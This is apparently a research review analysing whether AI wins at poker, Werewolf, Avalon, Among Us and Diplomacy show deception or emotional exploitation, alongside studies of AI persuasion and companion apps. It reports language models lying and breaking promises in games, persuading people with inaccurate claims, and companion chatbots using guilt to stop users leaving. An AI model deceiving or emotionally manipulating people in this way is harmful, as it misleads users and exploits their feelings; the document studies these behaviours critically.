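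A more direct test would be to check whom the agents bluff. Suppose Doyle folds to 70% of pot-sized bets and Anna folds to 40%. With a hopeless hand, a pot-sized bluff gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 pots on average against Doyle and loses 0.2 pots against Anna. Researchers could secretly swap the two names in an agent's notes. If the agent then bluffed Anna instead of Doyle, it would be using its notes to decide whom to deceive, and researchers wouldn't have to judge the reason for any single bluff. This switch could happen without changing the total number of bluffs.

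### Giving Werewolf players a list of suspects

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tested a language model in nine-player Werewolf with and without a summary of beliefs about the other players' roles, such as the names of the top suspects. All the players used the same DeepSeek model. The beliefs come from a separate program, which keeps, for each player, a probability for every role that each of the others might have, and revises it after claims, votes and deaths.

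The program works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a role divided by the probability against it. Each event adds

*w* × *d* × *c*

where *w* is the weight of that type of evidence, *d* is its direction for the role in question and *c* is how credible the speaker seems. Suppose Ben has a 30% chance of being a werewolf and Anna accuses him. If *w* is 0.8, *d* is 1 and Anna is fully credible, his probability rises to about 49%. If she is only half as credible, it rises to 39%. Gao and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so these are traceable estimates and not exact applications of Bayes' rule.

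| Who received the summaries | Games | Won by the village |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% |
| Village side only | 150 | 25.3% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% |

The first two conditions used the same random seeds, so Gao and colleagues could compare the games in pairs. The winner differed in 79 pairs, and the village won 58 of these with the summaries and 21 without. Chance is very unlikely to explain this difference.

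Werewolves won 68.7% of games when only they received summaries, compared with 79.5% when nobody did. This looks like evidence against the belief view, but Gao and colleagues supplied first-order beliefs, and a liar is supposed to need second-order ones. A werewolf already knows who the werewolves are. A list of likely roles may help it find the seer, but does not show who suspects it or who would believe its next lie.

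They also point out that the village gained more when the werewolves had the summaries than when the villagers did, which would be strange if the summaries just helped whoever read them. But the difference is nine wins in 150 games, which could easily be luck. Gao and colleagues treat these smaller comparisons as exploratory and leave the mechanism unresolved.

Players rarely did exactly what the summaries recommended. When every player had the summaries, only about 21% of the relevant actions were aimed at the top suspect. In a separate comparison, a prompt that urged players more strongly to follow the recommendation raised this figure from 25% to 28%. The village won 36.2% of 80 games with the stronger prompt, compared with 41.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

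Some of the village's improvement may have come from avoiding its own mistakes. The witch, a village role, can poison one player she suspects. Witches without summaries poisoned 22 players on their own side and 7 werewolves over 200 games, while witches with summaries poisoned 4 players on their own side and 7 werewolves. Poisoning fewer of its own players can win the village games even if the werewolves lie as often and as well as before.

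Gao and colleagues' logs could help researchers measure lying separately from winning. The logs record when a player acts against its belief summary, for example when a werewolf votes against its partner to look innocent, but Gao and colleagues leave classifying these cases on a large scale to future work. Researchers would also have to count the false statements and check how each one changed the other players' suspicions.

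### Taking the inference out of the language model

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer result about detecting deception, using the game Avalon. It presents an agent called GRAIL that leaves most of the reasoning about roles to a probabilistic model, and it illustrates the need for this with a puzzle. Two of five players are evil. A mission with Alice and Bob fails, and so does one with Carol and Dave. Each failed team must contain one of the two evil players, so Eve, the fifth player, must be good. Two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 missed this.

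GRAIL plays a six-player version of Avalon with two evil players and no Merlin, and combines three kinds of evidence about who is evil. A fixed rule requires that exactly two players are evil. A neural network trained on more than 100,000 recorded games estimates how likely each player is to be evil from the teams, votes and mission results. A language model processes the conversation and outputs only whether suspicion of a player should go up, go down or stay the same. GRAIL turns that output into a small adjustment, which is weighted more heavily later in the game, and then finds the most likely assignment of roles.

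Rahimirad and colleagues removed each part of GRAIL in turn. With only the language model's judgements, GRAIL did much worse when they used a smaller model. With only the probabilistic part, it still won 75% of games with the smallest language model (8 billion parameters). The full system did better than either part alone. Keeping track of who is probably evil clearly helps the good side, at least with small models.

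But GRAIL never plays an evil role, so these tests cannot show whether a liar would play worse without such a tracker. Rahimirad and colleagues suggest that producing deception requires second-order beliefs, which GRAIL does not have.

GRAIL's results against different evil teams weakly support that suggestion. ReCon, the agent that predicts how others will interpret its statement before making it, won 55% of its 20 games against GRAIL. DeepSeek-R1 won 30% and o4-mini won 10%. The belief view would predict this order, but ReCon ran on GPT-4.1, so the teams differed in their language models as well as in how they prepared their lies. A fairer comparison would have used GPT-4.1 with and without ReCon's prediction step.

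Rahimirad and colleagues also tested GRAIL against people playing the evil roles. Three copies of GRAIL and one human teammate won 10 of 15 games, while three copies of o4-mini and one human teammate won 4 of 15, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. GRAIL's estimates of who was evil were less certain when the evil players were people, which the researchers take as evidence that people deceive better than language models. People may instead have been harder to read because they played less predictably.

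### More lies, and more suspicion

Among Us makes it easier to distinguish lying from winning. Crewmates do tasks on a spaceship while one or two impostors secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whom to eject. An impostor can win by lying at these meetings, but also by killing quickly or surviving until time runs out.

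Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, reports 8,718 games with 21 language models. Before and after each discussion, the players state how likely they think each of the others is to be an impostor. Mirakhor scores an impostor's deception as

Δ*S* = the average, over all surviving crewmates, of (suspicion before − suspicion after).

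Suppose three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 before the discussion, and 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35 after it. The score is (−0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05)/3, or −0.05, which is negative because the crewmates became more suspicious on average.

When models played against copies of themselves, all 21 had negative average scores, ranging from −0.167 to −0.005. Impostors still won about 26% of these games. Mirakhor concludes that they won by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone by this measure.

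However, the measure may be too strict, because it covers the whole discussion and not just the impostor's part in it. Suppose a witness's testimony would have raised suspicion of the impostor from 0.30 to 0.70, but a false alibi holds it to 0.45. The impostor scores −0.15, even though the lie kept suspicion 0.25 lower than it would otherwise have been. To measure that effect, researchers could replay the meeting with the alibi replaced by silence and ask the crewmates again.

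Mirakhor's software also changed how often impostors lied. After a kill, it chooses a room for the impostor to claim as an alibi and prepares three lies for the next meeting: claiming to have been elsewhere, framing a crewmate, or saying that the victim was still alive in another room. A filter rejects statements that would give the impostor away, such as naming the scene of the killing, and makes the model try again. Impostors gave a false alibi in 54.6% of their statements with the filter on and 17.8% with it off.

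The menu of lies and the filter use the game's record of where people were and what they did, not estimates of what crewmates believe. A model can therefore lie three times as often without modelling its opponents any better, so the amount of lying is a poor measure of opponent modelling. Impostors had the menu and filter in the games that produced the negative scores, so frequent lies evidently did not stop the discussions from increasing suspicion.

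Mirakhor then had 20 of the models play against one another. Models that identified impostors more accurately as crewmates won more often in that role, with a correlation of 0.81. For impostors, the correlation between winning and Δ*S* was only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.42. Impostors' wins correlated better (0.47) with a measure that combines kills and survival, but that measure is almost a description of winning, so we can learn little from this correlation about how they won.

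Larger models were better at detecting impostors but no better at reducing suspicion of themselves. When copies of one model play each other, a better model's impostor also faces better crewmates, which could hide an improvement in its deception. Mirakhor found the same pattern when different models played each other, which makes this explanation less likely.

Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that deception rarely improved language models' win rates. In 1,100 games of Among Us, the models deceived mainly by equivocating and less often by outright lies, and they deceived more under social pressure. An impostor who says "I was around the middle of the map" is hard to contradict, but the answer may not give other players a reason to suspect someone else.

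### Telling lies and catching them

In the game Werewolf, a werewolf who lies about her role knows the truth and only has to say something false, while the villagers have to work out which of many statements are false. WOLF, a 2025 test based on the game, measured both lying and lie detection. Joshi reports that werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and that other players judged statements with an overall accuracy of about 52%. Joshi concludes that models produce deception considerably more easily than they detect it.

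The two percentages are hard to compare because one is a frequency and the other a success rate, and a werewolf could lie on every turn and convince nobody. WOLF's count of lies also depends on the speakers' own reports of whether they were honest, which may be wrong.

The 52% accuracy figure does not necessarily mean that the players did no better than a coin toss, because it is inconsistent with the other figures if they all describe the same statements. When players called a statement deceptive, they were right 71% to 73% of the time. If *D* of 100 statements are deceptive, and players flag *F* of the 100 and are right about 72% of those, they make 0.28*F* false accusations and miss *D* − 0.72*F* lies, a total of *D* − 0.44*F* errors. An accuracy of 52% means 48 errors, so *D* must be at least 48. But werewolves lied on only 31% of their turns, and villagers have less reason to lie. The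 figures must therefore come from different sets of statements or from different ways of averaging.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, examined how a single accusation affects a listener. They took 1,224 messages from 200 Werewolf games between language models, in which one player suspected or accused another. They put 40 configurations of open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, in the position of a villager who had seen the game so far. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), read the message, and then reported on a similar scale how far its view of each had moved.

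Accusations worked on average, even when werewolves made them. A werewolf's direct accusation raised suspicion of its target by 0.74, compared with 0.30 for a milder remark. Listeners also became less suspicious of the accuser. The effect depended heavily on how much they had trusted the accuser beforehand.

| Listener's view of the accuser | Rise in suspicion when a villager accuses | Rise in suspicion when a werewolf accuses |
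|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Yang and colleagues take the nearly equal figures in the first row as a sign that models accept accusations too readily from players they trust. This may be a little harsh, because a villager who trusts a werewolf does not know the player's role and has some reason to believe the accusation. The last row is more worrying, since listeners still became slightly more suspicious of a player accused by someone they thought was probably a werewolf. Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted this better. When they distrusted a werewolf, its accusation lowered their suspicion of the target by 0.12 on average.

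These results suggest that modelling a listener's beliefs could help a liar. A werewolf that waits until a listener trusts it before accusing someone shifts that listener's suspicion almost seven times as far as one that accuses while distrusted. But even a werewolf with no idea whom the others trust gains something from a blunt accusation, at least against these models. Yang and colleagues studied only the listeners, so their results do not show whether werewolves time their accusations this way. They also gave each listener its own earlier rating before asking for the change, which may have anchored the answer, and they did not test the leading closed models.

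### Broken promises in Diplomacy

Language models that played Diplomacy in 2025 experiments broke between 60% and 78% of their promises of support and attack. These figures cannot be compared directly with the rates of about 1% given earlier for Cicero, because Cicero's rates are per message and most messages do not contain a promise.

A high rate of broken promises could also come from a model that cannot follow its own plans. In Diplomacy, an order to support an ally must name the ally's unit and its destination. A model may promise support sincerely and then name the wrong province, forget the promise while writing its other orders, or promise the same army to two players. Mirakhor's crewmates had no reason to deceive, but with the speech filter turned off, 26.3% of their statements contained hallucinations, such as claims to have been in rooms they had never visited.

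As with Cicero, a record of the plan behind each promise would help to separate the two explanations. Researchers could get one by privately asking the model for its planned orders just before it makes a promise. If the plan matches the promise but the model then breaks the promise, the model either changed its plan later or failed to carry it out. Asking privately again just before the model submits its orders would help to tell these apart, because the second answer should differ from the first only if the plan changed.

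It would also help to know how often the model carries out plans it has told nobody about. Suppose it breaks 70% of its promises and fails to carry out 65% of its private plans. Poor execution would then be enough to explain most of the broken promises. If it failed to carry out only 5% of its private plans, poor execution could explain very few of them. A planned betrayal should also tend to benefit the player who breaks the promise, while a blunder should often leave that player worse off.

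Even when a model's promise contradicts its plan, the model may not be tracking its partner's trust. It may have learned only that friendly messages usually come before attacks. To test this, researchers could truthfully tell the model that its partner has seen its planned orders. If the model makes false promises because it expects its partner to rely on them, it should stop making this one, whereas a model that merely loses track of its plans should keep making and breaking promises at about the same rate.

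## What game success shows about exploiting emotion

A program that fools people at Diplomacy or Werewolf may not be able to exploit their fears or loneliness. Its wins would show that ability only if they came from deception rather than better tactics, and if the deception depended on what its victims felt. A system exploits an emotion if it gains from what somebody does because of that feeling. It can do this with or without recognising the feeling, and the two cases call for different evidence.

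### How much a win should change the estimate

A win is good evidence of emotional skill only if the program would have been much less likely to win without it. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a program has this skill. With the skill it would win a match 90% of the time, and without it 80% of the time. After a win, the chance that it has the skill is

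(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82, or about 22%.

The win raised the estimate by two percentage points. If a program without the skill would have won only 10% of the time, the same win would have raised it to 69%.

Further wins add less evidence of emotional skill than they seem to, because a program strong enough to win once without that skill will probably keep winning for the same reason. Treating each win as independent evidence would bring the estimate to about 45% after ten in a row, which is probably too high. The strength of the evidence depends most on how well a program would do without the skill, and that differs between games.

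A program that doesn't model emotion can do very well at poker. Pluribus and similar programs beat professionals using only cards and bets, so a win by another poker program is almost no evidence that it exploits emotion. Cicero's wins are no more informative, since it had no control over its tone and seems to have won mainly through tactics.

Language models are harder to judge. They learned from human writing, which is full of threats, apologies and flattery, and the messages they send in Werewolf or Avalon can carry emotion. A starting estimate of 20% may be too low for them. But they played most of their games against other language models, and in Among Us, impostors often won even though discussion made crewmates more suspicious of them. Researchers would need to know how well the same model plays against people when it cannot respond to their emotions. Without that comparison, studies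 that directly measure a model's influence on people are more useful than its game record.

### Facts and feelings in persuasion

In political conversations, AI models seem to persuade people mainly through facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain. Each model followed one of eight strategies. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and an instruction to give facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two strategies that pay more attention to the listener did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience.

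Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models about the person they were talking to, including the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. This added less than half a point on average. But the models had no measure of how the person felt, so the result doesn't show how much one would have helped.

A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did. They also averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, compared with the debaters' 54 words in about a minute and a half.

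When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it could say, but weaker evidence that emotion played no part. The limits on length and speed also reduced how understood people felt by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.8 for how strong they found the arguments. The AI was always told to rely on information, so the experiment never compared its use of facts with its use of emotional appeals. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts,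 although they chose their own approaches.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a way to mislead people without insight into their feelings. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners hardly noticed the difference. The share of false claims in a conversation correlated at only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. A system could therefore deceive somebody about politics by producing false claims quickly, with no more information about that person than a poker program has about its opponent.

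Emotional appeals look stronger when the aim is to make people act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 9,950 people to sign real petitions. Most of them first talked with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing that aim. One of the eight strategies told the model to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and accounts of injustice. Giving facts about the issue, which worked well on opinions, was the least effective strategy here. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the model combine all the others.

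The emotional strategy was not among the top three, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points. It clearly worked, but helping people plan when and how they would sign worked slightly better, at 21.2 points. The experiment did not test whether the model recognised anyone's emotions. The model was instructed to create a feeling, and a speech that moves most listeners can do that without any information about the person hearing it.

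Factual and emotional appeals are also hard to separate. In the last experiment with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the fundraisers by 6.6%. The AI was told to explain concretely what a donation achieves, but a sentence about what a pound buys for a hungry child is both kinds of appeal. Donors rated the AI above the fundraisers for arousing emotion, but they also rated it higher on all six other mechanisms in the questionnaire, so they may just have been reporting that it had convinced them.

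### Companion apps and the word "goodbye"

Some chatbots use emotional pressure even when they aren't playing a game. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied six companion apps, which offer users friendship, romance or emotional support. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's character and then saying goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the character tried to delay the user's exit, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something the user would miss.

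The users in this audit were software, so the apps had no real person's loneliness to recognise. A farewell was enough to trigger the reply. The apps may have adjusted their wording to the earlier conversation, but a simple rule like "answer a goodbye with guilt" could produce the same pattern. That rule needs only the other party's last action, one of the five kinds of information a bluffer can use. The apps' designers might understand why guilt works, or nobody might, if the company simply kept whatever held users longest.

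In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The baseline was probably low, since most people who say goodbye soon leave. De Freitas and colleagues traced the increase to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Somebody who stays to complain about a clingy chatbot is still using the app, so the app benefits from the anger it caused without needing to detect it.

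The tactic has drawbacks for the company too, because people who received these messages felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. An app that could tell which users would be flattered and which would be annoyed might drive fewer of them away, so recognising emotion could still be useful to the company.

Users often give chatbots this opportunity by saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chat systems, and in more than half of the longest ones. The people who spend the most time with a chatbot are therefore the most likely to give it this cue. A test based on Werewolf or poker would probably miss the danger, since an app can play both games badly and still send a guilt-inducing message when a user tries to leave.

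### What games without emotional channels leave open

People who worry about emotional exploitation can reply that these games were not a fair test. A poker program with no camera or microphone can't respond to frightened faces, so its play is not evidence about whether a similar program with those inputs could learn to read them.

The reply is strongest for language models, which already have several of the necessary abilities. They do well on written tests of emotional understanding, they can follow instructions to arouse outrage, and donors found Claude more empathetic than professional fundraisers. A developer could add descriptions of a player's face and voice to the prompt without retraining the model. Pluribus does not show that a system with these abilities will leave them unused. But the same argument undermines the original inference, because winning a game that has no emotional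 channel cannot show that a program is good at using one.

The benefit of reading an opponent's emotions is uncertain. Hoegen, Stratou and Gratch (2017), in *Incorporating Emotion Perception into Opponent Modeling for Social Dilemmas*, recorded people playing ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma over a silent video link. They trained a model to predict each player's next move from the earlier moves and the other player's latest facial expression. The model was 74.2% accurate using moves alone and 74.4% accurate with facial expressions added.

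The average benefit looks negligible partly because it includes many rounds in which both players were cooperating and a facial expression could change little. Expressions helped more after one player had exploited the other. Hoegen and colleagues then used the model to plan a whole game, choosing both moves and expressions. The best plan scored 70 out of a possible 100 points with a neutral face and 90 with well-chosen smiles, which kept the simulated opponent cooperating while the planner defected in eight of the ten rounds.

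The simulated opponent was the prediction model, so the plan may have exploited the model's mistakes more than any human weakness. Hoegen and colleagues expected real people to change their strategy against such a player. Still, the simulation shows how a small gain in accuracy can lead to a large gain in points, because a planner can steer the game towards the few moments when an expression makes a difference.

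### Removing and swapping the cues

A better experiment would extend the one proposed for MultiMind by changing the emotional cues from human opponents while keeping the strategic content the same. A language model would play Werewolf against people over video, receiving a transcript and a short description of each speaker's face and voice. Researchers would give it accurate descriptions in some games, none in others, and in the rest descriptions of a different player who was in a similar position. The swapped descriptions keep the amount and style of text the same, so if accurate ones help more, the benefit must come from their information about the particular player.

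Researchers could test whether the model uses Ben's fear without organising new games. They could stop a recorded game just before the model speaks and run that decision many times, describing Ben as calm in half the runs and frightened in the other half. If the model accuses him equally often in both, it isn't using the description. If it accuses him more often when he is described as frightened, it is using his fear, though not necessarily well.

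Emotion in the words themselves is harder to isolate. An editor could shorten "I'm terrified, I saw Anna by the body" to "I saw Anna by the body", and independent readers could check that the claim was unchanged. But a werewolf and a villager may be frightened for different reasons, so the cut also removes a clue about the speaker's role. A model that uses this clue to guess the role is reading a tell, as a poker player does, and isn't necessarily exploiting the worse decisions people make when frightened.

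To separate these, researchers could randomly assign players, with their consent, a frustrating or a pleasant task before the game, so that mood would carry no information about roles. If the model won more against frustrated players when it had accurate descriptions than when it had swapped ones, it would be exploiting the frustration itself.

Detecting an effect on wins takes far more games than detecting an effect on choices. If the cues raised the model's win rate from 50% to 55%, researchers would need about 1,560 games in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% threshold. MultiMind's experiment with human volunteers had only 80. It would be sensible to test choices first and run the long series of games only if the cues changed the model's choices.

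*Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026) already tested parts of this design. Pairs of people played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some saw a simple cartoon face that copied their partner's expressions, while others saw no face. People cooperated more when they could see the face. An AI could replace one of the players, and the cartoon makes it easy to remove an expression or substitute another.

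*The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (2022) put people against a computer agent and varied both its strategy and its expressions over 20 rounds. The expressions strongly affected how people said they felt, while their decisions depended strongly on the agent's actions in earlier rounds. A program may therefore change its opponents' mood and gain little from it, and measuring only their feelings would exaggerate its influence on their decisions.

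Experiments between language models cannot settle that point, since people may react differently. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), models bargained over prices while acting out assigned emotions. Angry buyers got large concessions but rarely closed a deal, while happy buyers closed more deals with smaller concessions, a trade-off similar to the one in *EvoEmo*.

In the experiment closest to the full design, reported in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues, 2026), 66 students bargained twice with a robot over the details of a shared holiday. The robot used each student's face to estimate how pleasant their feeling was (valence) and how intense it was (arousal). It became more inclined to hold out for a better deal if the sum of the two had risen since the last turn, and more inclined to concede if the sum had fallen.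 Facial expressions had less effect on its bargaining as the deadline approached.

Both sessions used the same bargaining rules, but the robot read faces with a fixed model in one and a model that adapted to the student in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot earned 0.75 with the adaptive model and 0.73 with the fixed one. Students conceded in 37% of their moves with the adaptive model, compared with 28% with the fixed one. The difference in the robot's earnings was statistically significant, but its 95% interval ran from 0.004 to 0.040, so it could be close to zero.

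This shows that changing how a machine processes faces can change what it wins from people, but not that the robot understood them better. Keskin and colleagues had no independent measure of what the students felt, and the adaptive model learned from the fixed model's own estimates. The adaptive model's readings of arousal were higher and more varied than the fixed model's, which may have affected the bargaining even if they were no more accurate.

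The rule can also confuse anger with excitement. If a student's arousal rises by 0.5 and valence falls by 0.3, the sum rises by 0.2 and the robot is inclined to hold firm, as it would with someone growing keener on the deal. Holding firm against an angry person may sometimes work, but the robot wouldn't have succeeded by reading the person's emotion correctly.

Both versions used the student's face, so the experiment cannot show how well the robot would have done without it. Keskin and colleagues suggest a comparison with feedback that ignores emotion. Researchers could add sessions in which the robot receives readings from a previous student's face. If it earned just as much in those sessions, its success would not depend on reading the current student's face.
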